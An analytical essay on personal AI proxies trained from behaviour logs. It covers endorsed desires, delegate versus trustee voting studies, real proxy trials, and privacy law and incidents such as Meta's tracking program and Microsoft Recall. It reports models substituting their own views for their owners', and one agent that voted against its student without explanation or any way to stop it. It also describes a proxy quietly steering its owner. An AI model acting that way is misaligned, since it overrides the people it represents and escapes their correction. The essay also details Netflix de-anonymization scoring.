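Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes desires for things from desires about one's own desires. Wanting to place a bet is a first-order desire, and wanting to be rid of the urge to bet is a second-order desire. Frankfurt compared two people addicted to the same drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean instead. The willing addict is content with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Two bettors could differ in the same way even if the logs of their bets were identical.

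Frankfurt also noticed that someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving for a drug to understand them better, but not want to take it. A proxy that ordered the drug because of this wish would have misinterpreted it.

The argument for this policy is that a proxy should serve the desires its owner endorses, and that neither habits nor hasty instructions reliably show which desires those are. The proxy would help the unwilling bettor stop, even if she told it to bet on a Saturday night, and would not try to stop the willing one.

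The main objection to following what the owner would endorse is that the proxy has to predict the result of thinking the owner hasn't done yet, and there may be no result to predict. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes preferences in new situations as something people form by reflecting, and proposes guided dialogue to help them do it. For example, a man who can't decide whether to leave his wife may have no endorsed preference for the proxy to predict.

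Changing wishes create a further problem, because someone has to decide when the owner's approval counts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement from the standpoint of the person's preferences at the end of a period:

*J*(*τ*) = *D*(*τ*; *θ*_T),

where *τ* is everything that happened, *θ*_T is what the person prefers at the final time *T*, and *D* measures how far they support what happened. The answer depends on *T*. A man who leaves his marriage may regret it after three months and be glad of it after five years.

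Even a fixed date might not determine which course the proxy should help him take. In five years he may be glad he stayed if the proxy helps him repair the marriage, and equally glad he left if it helps him leave. He could approve of either course because the proxy's help also changes him, and with him the judgment he will later make. *Constructive Alignment* mentions requiring approval over a longer window instead of at a single moment, but both courses could pass that test too.

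A proxy can therefore follow what its owner would endorse in the case of the unwilling bettor, who would probably regret the betting whenever anyone asked her, but not in the case of the husband. His proxy should find a counselor or a lawyer if he asks for one, but it should not send his wife a letter based on a prediction of what he will decide.

### When helping the owner becomes steering

Two of Gwern's principles are in tension here. Mental sovereignty forbids a design that guides the principal in any way that doesn't come from the principal, but self-actualization requires the proxy to help the principal develop their ideals, morals and personality, instead of settling for an average of what they already want.

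The principles don't conflict if the bettor has decided for herself to quit, because the guidance then comes from her. A company rule that blocked all customers from betting would violate sovereignty, even if it helped most of them. Gwern says explicitly that the principal's ethics are not the developer's problem.

The question is harder when the ideal comes from the proxy. Suppose the bettor has never thought of quitting. Her proxy notices that she sounds happier after evenings with friends and mentions this every few days. After two months, she agrees that she should stop betting. She now endorses quitting, but her endorsement can't show that the guidance came from her, because the proxy helped to produce that endorsement. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI delegate may pursue a person's stated objective while gradually reducing their capacity to revise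 it, and argues that satisfying a preference the system induced is not the same as flourishing.

That suggests considering how the proxy affects the owner's ability to disagree. Some of Gwern's readers would like a proxy that argues with them, and open argument is fairly safe because the owner can answer back. Quietly hiding the messages that the woman's betting friends send her is much worse, unless she asked for that and can undo it.

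A proxy can also steer its owner by keeping things as they are. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object that AI representatives extrapolate from a person's answers to an initial survey and so treat preferences as static. Repeating the survey from time to time could fix that. Their deeper objection is that a voter who sends a proxy loses the chance to change their mind by dealing directly with people who disagree. Similarly, if the man who is losing his faith has a proxy that answers his pastor as warmly as he used to, it may prevent the conversation that would have restored his faith or ended it.

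### Simulated votes by delegates and trustees

Political theorists have argued about a similar choice for centuries. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee votes for what he judges best for them. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using language models. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans. Four models voted on a series of policies on behalf of each person. Five policies concerned subjects on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, tariffs, fluoride in water and vaccination. The others concerned contested subjects, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage.

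As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person, on a scale from 0 to 100, and voted for the option with the higher total. In one version it gave a score *u_t* for each of six five-year periods, which the researchers combined as

*U* = Σ *αᵗu_t*, for *t* = 0 to 5.

If *α* is 1, all thirty years count equally. A smaller *α* gives later years less weight. For example, suppose "yes" on a policy scores 40 in the first five years and 60 in each later five-year period, while "no" scores 60 and then 50. With *α* = 1, "yes" wins by 340 to 310. With the same scores and *α* = 0.5, "no" wins by about 108 to 98, so whoever sets *α* decides the vote.

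A simpler version used only two scores per option, combined as *U* = *αu*_short + (1 − *α*)*u*_long. The effect of *α* is reversed here, so a smaller value gives more weight to the long-term score.

The researchers also asked each model for its own position, without giving it a biography. On contested policies, trustees that favored the long term moved toward the model's own position. GPT-4o's votes matched its own view 63 percent of the time as a delegate and 83 percent as a trustee. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. The change varied widely across groups.

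| Fictional voters | Delegate votes matching the model's view | Trustee votes matching the model's view |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On the settled issues, trustees usually agreed with the experts more often than delegates did. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. GPT-4o mini was an exception, partly because its trustee votes on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording of the policy. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to produce reliable scores.

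They describe the result as a trade-off between better-informed votes and more biased ones. A simpler possibility is that the trustee just drifted toward the model's own opinions. That would produce both findings, because each model already agreed with the experts on all five settled issues. Separating the two explanations would require settled questions on which the model starts out wrong.

The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask whether they would endorse the trustee's votes, and the models are now old. Still, the results are a good reason to treat the bettor and the husband differently. Experts agree that compulsive gambling does harm, and a model's opinion about it is probably sound. They don't agree on whether a particular man should keep his faith or his marriage, so a proxy that judged his long-term interests might mostly be giving him the model's opinion.

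### Proxies that acted for real people

Two trials in 2026 let proxies act for real people. Both built the proxies from interviews, not from logs of everyday choices.

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a text file. At intervals set by the user, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those it thinks it knows enough about, and writes an opinion from its notes without consulting anyone. The agents also propose and rank joint statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. Users can instead send their agent to a particular deliberation, and it interviews them on that topic first.

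Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, found that opinions agents wrote without the user were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. Their average similarity to other opinions in the same deliberation was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview, where 1 is the maximum. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The researchers think the opinions may reflect the model's own view of a topic.

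Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similar opinions aren't necessarily wrong. But these agents were supposed to act as delegates and express their users' views. A proxy may therefore fall back on the model's opinions when it has too little information about its owner's, even if nobody asked it to judge the owner's interests.

Users could correct anything their agent had written, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site ever revised one. A weekly email showed each user the action that seemed most likely to misrepresent them. Low and Duys think people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything, so users might be more careful with a proxy that handled their money.

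The site also couldn't tell whether a user who revised an opinion was correcting a mistake or had changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. If the man losing his faith says the proxy got him wrong, it should reconsider what it inferred from his past. If he says he has changed, the old record was accurate but no longer applies.

The other trial took place in Andrew Hall's class at Stanford's business school. In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, Hall, Fleming and Mayhew (2026) first had thirty undergraduates vote on ten real shareholder proposals. The students then talked to an AI about how they make such decisions. The system saved their answers in a file and added it to the prompt of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

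On average, the agents matched their students' votes on 62 percent of the proposals, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Two agents matched all ten votes. One of their students had asked for questions that would be especially hard for her, and the other had told the AI to challenge his answers. These methods are worth trying again, but two students are too few to show that they work.

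A week later the agents voted on the three most divisive proposals. Each agent had 100 tokens for buying and selling votes, and the students could watch but not intervene. One agent voted against its student on all three, made no deals and gave no clear reason. Chance could explain this. An agent that is right 62 percent of the time gets three proposals in a row wrong with probability 0.38³, or about 5 percent, so one or two of thirty agents should do so. It is more worrying that the student couldn't find out why the agent voted that way or stop it.

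Some of the other agents didn't know how much their students cared. One switched sides on the proposal that mattered most to its student, who suspected that she hadn't given it enough to defend her position under pressure. Another sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the others, which pleased him. A proxy that knows only which side its owner favors can't make such trades sensibly.

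The interviews also produced a good example of an endorsed preference. After ten questions, one student asked the AI how it would vote on questions he hadn't answered yet. It replied that he wanted things to be transparent but didn't want to restrict them. He had never put it that way and thought it was exactly right. Hall and colleagues write that at other times it felt more as if they were letting Claude do the thinking for them.

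### Acting on the record and asking about conflicts

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) proposes a practical compromise for voting, in which the proxy needs to ask its owner only when past behavior doesn't clearly indicate a position. The owner decides how often it asks. A general proxy could similarly follow the record in routine matters and ask when the record conflicts with something the owner has said. It would order the usual groceries but check before placing the bettor's usual bet, because she once said she wanted to stop.

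How much of the owner's time the questions take depends on how often conflicts occur. If a proxy makes 200 decisions a day and a quarter of them involve a conflict, as in Ellis and Huang's experiment, the owner will face 50 questions, which take 25 minutes at half a minute each. Everyday decisions probably produce fewer conflicts than choices between gambles, and at 2 percent there would be only four questions. One answer can also settle many later cases. But Gwern doesn't want the number of questions to fall to zero, because he wouldn't trust a proxy that never asks.

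When the proxy asks a question can matter more than how many questions it asks. If it asks the bettor about a bet on Saturday night, she will decide under the impulse she wanted help with. It would do better to ask her on a quiet morning what rule she wants, and to let her change the rule at any time, with the change taking effect a day later. The time limits in Allcott's experiment worked in much the same way. The delay stops her from dropping the rule on a bad evening but still lets her change it if she has really reconsidered.

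The wording of a question can also change the owner's answer, so a proxy that chooses its own questions can influence the answers it acts on. Low and Duys give the example of a parent whose agent asks about banning social media for children under 15. The parent leans toward a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

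This compromise does nothing for a bettor who has never mentioned her betting, because the log then has no statement to conflict with. The proxy also needs a list of matters it always asks about, such as large sums of money and anything the owner can't undo. It would be better for the owner, not the developer, to write this list.

People who get many requests for approval tend to stop reading them. Suppose 90 percent of a proxy's drafts are right, and the owner approves all of those along with 60 percent of the wrong ones. An approved draft is then right with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 94 percent, so the approval adds very little. A careless "yes" to a bet also does harm later, because the proxy records it as both a choice and a statement. Since the two now agree, the proxy has less reason to ask next time.

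AI Frontiers warns that people may start to believe an AI's version of their preferences. A message such as "You usually oppose this, so shall I vote no?" increases that risk, because agreeing takes less effort than thinking. For important decisions, the proxy could hide its prediction until the owner has answered. This takes longer than approving a suggestion, but the answer is the owner's own and can be used to check the prediction.

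## Privacy and consent, for the person recorded and for everyone else on the screen

A record detailed enough to train a proxy also contains much that has nothing to do with the owner's taste in posts. The same screen shows bank balances, medical messages, complaints from the boss, and the words of friends who don't know that anyone is recording.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what a person wants. Article 7 requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. These conditions suit a blood test or a single survey quite well but fit continuous recording badly, even when the person being recorded installed the recorder.

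### What the owner can agree to

Someone who starts a recorder can't foresee what it will capture or what a model will infer from it, whereas a patient who agrees to a blood test knows roughly what the laboratory will measure. A clinic may send biopsy results three days after the recording starts. Few Facebook users would have expected their Likes to indicate their sexual orientation, and a model built in 2030 may find things in a 2026 recording that no current model can.

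Reviewing the recording afterwards would help, but there is too much of it. Recording four frames a second for eight hours a day produces 115,200 frames, which would take more than three hours to view at ten frames a second. Most owners could review only a summary, and the model that wrote it may have left out something they would have wanted to remove.

A stated purpose should limit how the data is used later, but "training a proxy" is a very loose limit. The same data could train a model to sort newsletters, answer mail, or help an insurer guess how a customer would react to a higher premium. A narrower statement would name the decisions the proxy may make and require a new agreement for any other kind. The company that makes the recorder may also be sold. People who installed Rewind chose a small independent company, which now belongs to Meta.

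Someone who installs a recorder on their own computer is usually free to refuse. Refusing is harder if an insurer offers a discount to customers who share their logs, or if an employer installs the recorder. Under the GDPR, consent is less likely to be valid if a company demands it in return for a service that doesn't need the data.

Consent is hardest to withdraw once training has begun, because deleting a file does not undo what a model learned from it. Training on a message slightly changes a huge number of weights, which later training changes again, so nobody can find the message in the weights and remove it. The model may still be able to reproduce it. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output hundreds of passages from its training data word for word. Some contained names, phone numbers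 and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one document.

The surest way to remove a message is to retrain without it. For a proxy that updates its weights every night, this means going back to a copy of the weights from before the message arrived and repeating every later update without the message. If the owner asks in month 36 to remove a message from month 2, the system has to repeat almost three years of training and destroy every copy of the weights saved in between. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) reduces the work by dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each. With ten parts, a deletion takes about a tenth of the retraining, but each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, and one person's log is already small.

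Withdrawal is easier if the proxy keeps its information in a store outside the model, where the owner can delete an entry. But conclusions the system has drawn from that entry may remain. For example, deleting a screenshot of a wedding invitation doesn't delete a note, based on that screenshot, that the owner needs a suit. A careful system would store with each note a list of the observations behind it, so that deleting an observation also deletes or revises the notes that depend on it. As a last resort, the owner can discard the whole model, which isn't an option for people whose data went into a model that serves millions of users.

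### A group chat in the record

The owner can't consent on behalf of a bystander, meaning anyone whose messages, face or data enter the record without their agreement. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to judge such cases. She argues that information comes with the norms of the setting where it was shared, and that people object when it is passed on in ways that break those norms. For example, patients expect a doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

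Nissenbaum compares flows of information by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose eight friends are planning a weekend trip in a group chat. Tom writes that he can't come because he has started treatment for a drinking problem. Nadia, who is also in the chat, is recording her screen to train a proxy. Months later, a colleague of hers who is thinking of hiring Tom writes to ask her whether he is reliable, and the proxy replies.

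| | Tom tells the group | The recorder copies the chat | The proxy answers the colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| About whom | Tom | Tom | Tom |
| Sender | Tom | Nadia's recorder | Nadia's proxy |
| Recipient | Seven friends | The company that hosts the log | Someone who might hire Tom |
| Terms | In confidence, among friends | Word for word, to train a model | In reply to a business question |

The information is the same throughout, but the recipient and the terms change at each step. Almost everyone would call it a betrayal if the proxy mentioned the treatment, but it's less clear whether the copying is one. Nissenbaum asks whether the new flow serves the aims of the setting, so a departure from custom isn't always wrong. If the recording leads the proxy to remind Nadia not to bring wine to Tom's birthday, it serves their friendship, and Tom might be glad of it. But if Tom had known about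 the recorder, he might not have written the message, and the group would have lost something even if nothing ever leaked.

Tom's message was already on eight phones and Nadia could have repeated it to anyone, but she would have had to decide to do so, and Tom could have held her responsible. A proxy might repeat it only because a search for "Tom" and "reliable" found it. Even if the friends had agreed to have their messages disappear after a day, the recording would keep them in a screenshot.

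Nissenbaum's approach is better at showing what has changed than at settling disagreements. Nadia and Tom may sincerely disagree about what friends may do with each other's messages. Norms can also change. If everyone comes to assume that someone is logging their chats, people like Tom will have less basis for complaint, even though they will also have fewer places to confide in anyone.

Asking everyone for consent rarely works with more than a few people. If each of the seven others has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, all seven will agree about 70 percent of the time. Across twenty such groups with different members, the chance that nobody refuses is less than one in a thousand. Asking may still be legally required for recordings with sound, since California and several other US states require everyone in a confidential call to agree to being recorded.

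Nadia could instead keep public posts in full and reduce private messages to events, such as "replied to a friend after two minutes". This wouldn't affect the ten-post test, which uses only public material. It would make it much harder to train a proxy to answer her friends, because the log would record that she replied but not what she was replying to.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

At work, even the person at the keyboard may have no real choice. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing tracking software on their work computers. The software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work apps and websites, according to Fortune (2026). Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* notes that close monitoring of clicks and scrolls had long been a condition of using Meta's products.

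Meta called the program the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) and intended it to train general agents that can operate a computer, not copies of individual employees. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that Meta's models still struggled with simple operations such as choosing from dropdown menus. A spokesman said the company would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance.

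Meta employees could not refuse to be tracked. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's head of technology: "There is no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop."

Within weeks, internal documents showed that the program was broader than Meta had first described. The Daily Herald's *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course*, which carries a Reuters report, says the program covered more than 200 apps and websites. The software also captured emails and direct messages that colleagues abroad sent to people in the United States, so it recorded many of Meta's European employees as bystanders. Meta told them that it would separate the data from employees' identities and therefore couldn't look up or delete any one person's data.

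Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the European privacy group NOYB, argued that employees wrote these messages to do their jobs, and that feeding them into an AI model is incompatible with that purpose. Her argument closely resembles Nissenbaum's and has legal force under the GDPR, which generally bars companies from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for.

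In May, leaflets appeared in Meta's bathrooms and meeting rooms and on its vending machines, asking employees whether they wanted to work at an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". To Vima reports that this was about a week before the company planned to lay off 10 percent of its workforce. Some employees feared they were training their own replacements.

In June, after more than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the program, Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for full exemptions. heise online's *After protests* reports that the software would also summarize activity instead of recording the exact words people typed, and that Meta said only a few engineers had access to the raw data. By then, some employees had repeatedly ignored the consent prompt, and others had disabled the program through their device settings.

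WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reports that on June 22 a Meta engineer announced that databases of MCI material had been open to anyone inside the company. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) lists private conversations, performance-related information and transcriptions among the exposed material. Meta suspended the program the same day. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) attributes the exposure to a permissions mistake rather than an outside attack. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth had promised tight control of the data, but Futurism reports that he admitted the program fell short of the standards set in its own privacy review.

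In mid-September the program was still suspended but not canceled, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The petition had passed 1,800 signatures. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned, but it had not explained how it used the data or said whether it had already trained any model on it.

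Employees don't have a free choice when they must accept a consent prompt to use a computer they need for work. European data protection authorities say employees can seldom consent freely because they depend on their employer, and refusing is even harder when the company is laying off a tenth of its staff. Even an optional program could pressure people who fear for their jobs. Employees can use the pause button before opening a medical form, but not before an unexpected message appears.

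The changes at Meta followed a petition and a security failure, not individual refusals. This suggests that employees need collective agreements or legal limits more than better consent forms. These protections would matter even more if an employer wanted to build personal proxies of its staff, because the data couldn't be separated from people's identities and someone would have to decide who keeps the proxy when an employee leaves.

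### European law

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organization holds about them, including what it has inferred, normally within a month. Article 20, on portability, lets them receive data they have provided in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and transfer it to another service. European regulators count observed data, such as a search history, as provided by the person, but not what a company infers from it.

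These rights could help a proxy's developer obtain records that ordinary exports leave out. If a platform stores which posts it showed an account holder, that record is probably their personal data, and they can request it specifically instead of relying on the standard download. Article 15 also protects bystanders, since a copy must not adversely affect the rights of others. A platform might reasonably black out Tom's messages before sending Nadia her data.

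The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", which probably covers Nadia while she records her own screen at home for her own use. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union refused this exemption to a man who had mounted a camera on his house to protect his family, because the camera also filmed a public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court refused it to a church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page.

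Neither case involved a screen recorder, but both suggest where the exemption might end. The exemption would be hard to claim for a proxy that answers Nadia's customers or posts in public. It doesn't cover a company that hosts her log. That company needs a legal basis for processing Tom's messages, even though Tom has never heard of it. His drinking problem makes this harder, because the GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data. The same court held in 2022 that these conditions can apply to data that reveals something sensitive only indirectly, so removing every explicit mention of Tom's treatment might not be enough.

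In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would count as personal only for an organization that could reasonably be expected to identify the person. Companies could more easily rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data, though people could object. Companies could also refuse a person's request for their data if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting that data. This last change could matter a great deal for personal proxies, because a platform might argue that someone who wants a record of their feed to train one isn't trying to protect their data.

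### The Video Privacy Protection Act

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but it has had a strict law on video privacy since 1988. Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA) after a newspaper published a list of films that Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork had rented. The act forbids a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing personally identifiable information about a consumer (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court to Clarify Meaning of “Consumer” Under VPPA*). Knisely, a lawyer at Duane Morris, puts damages at $2,500 per violation.

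The act applies when a streaming service passes a viewing history to someone else, such as a company that builds proxies. It doesn't stop people from recording what they watch themselves. To share the history, the service needs the viewer's written consent, in a form separate from its other terms. That consent lasts two years at most, and the viewer can withdraw it earlier. A recorder that had to ask for consent on a separate page every two years would meet a higher standard than most consent screens do.

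Most current lawsuits concern tracking code on websites. In *Salazar v. Paramount Global*, a man subscribed to a sports site's email newsletter and watched videos on the site. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court to Define Who Counts as a Consumer under VPPA* (2026) describes his claim that Meta's code made his browser send Meta his Facebook ID and the page's address.

The courts disagree about whether a newsletter subscriber is a "consumer" under the act. According to Baker Botts, federal appeals courts in the Sixth Circuit and the District of Columbia require a subscription to audiovisual material, while those in the Second and Seventh Circuits accept other goods and services from the same company. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to resolve the conflict, and the case falls in the term that began in October, according to Thompson Coburn's *Supreme Court Takes Up VPPA ‘Consumer’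 Question*. In a June brief, RILA's *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026), a retailers' group argues for the narrower reading and says that stores face abusive class actions over routine website videos. If the Court adopts that reading, the act will not protect people who watch a site's free videos after signing up only for its newsletter.

Several courts decide whether data identifies a viewer by asking whether an ordinary person could identify the viewer from it. In *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025), the Second Circuit held that a Facebook ID embedded in computer code does not meet this test. But the recipient in such cases is Meta, which can match the ID to a name immediately. Because the test depends on an ordinary person's skills, it gives viewers the least protection from the companies that can identify them most easily.

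### Police access and the third-party doctrine

American constitutional law treats a log at home differently from one on a company's server. Police generally need a warrant to search a person's house or phone. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people can lose this protection for information they give to someone else. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) quotes the rule from *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that a person has "no legitimate expectation of privacy" in information they voluntarily turn over to third parties. Applied literally, this rule would leave a proxy's log unprotected once it reached the cloud.

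The Supreme Court has been narrowing the doctrine. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that in *Carpenter* (2018) the Court had already applied the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, to police obtaining days or months of location records from a phone company. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, concerned a much shorter record, covering two hours according to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026). After a credit union robbery in Virginia, police identified a suspect with a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were near a certain place at a certain time.

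The Court held, six to three, that obtaining this data was a search. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) quotes Justice Kagan's conclusion that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their phone's location, even when a technology company holds them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports her view that people keep this expectation even if they opted in to Google's location history. Justice Alito disagreed.

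The ruling should help people who keep a proxy's log in the cloud. This is because a screen recording usually reveals far more than two hours of locations, and installing a recorder is a choice much like turning on location history. But the case was about location, and lower courts will have to decide how far its reasoning extends. A search can also be lawful, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable, as Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) notes. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it wouldn't stop a spouse's lawyer from demanding the log in a divorce case, wherever the owner keeps it.

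### Why removing names is not enough

A company might hope to avoid most of these problems by removing names, as Meta planned to do. Netflix tried this in 2006, when it published about 100 million film ratings by some 480,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It replaced names with random numbers but kept the date of each rating.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, showed that a few movie ratings and their approximate dates can identify a subscriber's record in Netflix's anonymized data. Eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99 percent of the records. For 68 percent, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

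Their method compares what an attacker knows with every record in the dataset and gives each record a score of

Σ *wᵢ* (*e*^(−*rᵢ*/1.5) + *e*^(−*dᵢ*/30)), with *wᵢ* = 1/log *nᵢ*,

where *rᵢ* is the difference between the two ratings of film *i*, *dᵢ* is the difference between their dates in days, and *nᵢ* is the number of subscribers who rated the film. Rare films count for more. One that 100 subscribers rated has 2.5 times the weight of one that 100,000 rated, because log 100,000 is 2.5 times log 100. Small errors reduce the score only slightly. If the ratings match and the dates are three days apart, the bracket is 1 + *e*^(−0.1), or 1.90, compared with 2 for a perfect match.

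The person may not be in the dataset at all, so the method accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried it on the public ratings of about fifty IMDb users and found two of them in the Netflix data, with leads of about 28 and 15 standard deviations. Anyone could then have seen films that these two had rated on Netflix but not in public, including some that suggested their politics or religion.

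Two matches in fifty is a stronger result than it may sound, because Netflix had published only a fraction of its subscribers' records, so most of the fifty were probably not in the data. In 2009 a group of subscribers sued Netflix under the VPPA. One of them was a lesbian mother who had not come out and feared that her ratings would expose her. The following year, Netflix canceled its plans for a second contest.

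Logs of everyday choices are probably even easier to match. A reply on a social network is usually public and timestamped. If a log with no name attached contains the same reply at the same second, that match identifies the log's owner and links them to everything else in it, including posts they read without responding. Rounding the times and removing the replies would make matching harder, but the sequence of sites a person visits can also identify them.

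Removing names from data can leave people worse off. Meta's employees could not have their data deleted because the company had separated it from their identities. But someone who had a copy of the data and knew a few facts about an employee might still have been able to find that person's data.

### The objections to Microsoft Recall

Microsoft's screen recorder, Recall, was heavily criticized even though it kept everything on the owner's computer from the start. When Microsoft announced it in May 2024, the company planned to turn it on by default on new Copilot+ PCs, and Recall did not hide passwords or account numbers that appeared on the screen.

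The security researcher Kevin Beaumont examined an early version of Recall and found that it stored the text from its snapshots in an ordinary database file. The computer's disk encryption protected the file from a thief who removed the disk, but not from malicious software that ran while the owner was logged in. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, soon released a program called TotalRecall that copied and searched the database. Britain's data protection regulator asked Microsoft what safeguards it had.

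In June Microsoft made Recall opt-in, required owners to confirm their identity with a face, fingerprint or PIN before using it, and promised stronger encryption. A few days later it postponed the release. In September it announced a redesign that moved the snapshots and the search index into an enclave, a part of memory that other programs can't read, even with administrator rights. It also added a filter for sensitive information and let people remove Recall completely.

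These changes answered Beaumont's main objection, but the filter still missed some sensitive information. In December 2024 Avram Piltch of the technology site Tom's Hardware typed a credit card number into a plain text window, next to the name of the card, and Recall saved it. It also saved a loan application with a Social Security number, though it left out the payment pages of two online shops. A filter that recognizes payment pages may easily miss a card number that appears somewhere unexpected.

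The redesign also did nothing for the people who write to the computer's owner, because only the owner can choose whether to turn Recall on. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal therefore began marking its Windows window as copy-protected, so that Recall and other screenshot tools capture only a blank space. Signal warned that this could interfere with screen readers and other accessibility software. The browser Brave also blocked Recall by default that summer.

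### Where to keep the log and how much to keep

Storing the log locally protects it from a hosting company's employees, future buyers and security mistakes. It also leaves the owner responsible for security, and a stolen password or infected laptop can expose the whole log. Shaikh and colleagues released their code so that people can do much of the work on equipment they own or manage, but most people would need to rent equipment to train a model like LongNAP.

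Gwern wants an interface that runs locally, but he doubts that an open-source community could secure such a system against attackers who use the latest AI, so he would rather have a startup do it. A company can afford better security than most households, but it also gives attackers many logs to steal in one place. Suppose 10,000 people keep their logs at home and 2 percent suffer a breach each year, exposing 200 logs. If a company held the same logs and had a 0.5 percent yearly risk of a total breach, it would expose an average of 50 logs a year, with all 10,000 exposed in one year out of 200 and none in the others.

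Attested servers reduce how much an owner has to trust the company. Each server has a chip with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer. When the server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with that key. The owner's device checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software, and sends data only if they match. The server encrypts its memory so that even its operators shouldn't be able to read it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses this kind of design for AI requests too demanding for a phone.

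Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless, so outside experts still have to inspect it. The protection also depends on the chips keeping their keys secret. In October 2025, researchers connected a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys that let them forge attestations, an attack called TEE.fail. It requires physical access to the server, so the risk comes mainly from the data center's own staff. Apple's design discards each request after answering it, but a proxy needs a lasting memory, so the owner has to keep that memory encrypted somewhere and send the relevant parts with each request.

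Redaction removes sensitive details before they are stored, wherever the log is kept. Even a very good filter misses a lot in a continuous recording. If 50 sensitive details appear on the screen each day and the filter catches 99 percent of them, it misses about 180 a year. Details that look harmless alone can also identify a person in combination. Researchers identified some Netflix subscribers this way, by matching anonymized movie ratings with public reviews.

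Exclusion lists are more reliable than filters for the apps they cover, because the recorder doesn't have to interpret what is on the screen. However, the owner has to know in advance where sensitive material will appear. Someone who excludes their banking app and Signal will still record emails from the bank and a friend's secret sent by text message. Recording only a short list of permitted apps, such as one social feed and one news site, would be safer. This also protects most bystanders, and it would suit a proxy that only has to choose posts.

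Retention limits reduce how much a single breach can expose. If the system deletes raw recordings after six hours, a thief gets at most six hours of them. But this doesn't delete the notes or model weights that the system has already derived from the recordings.

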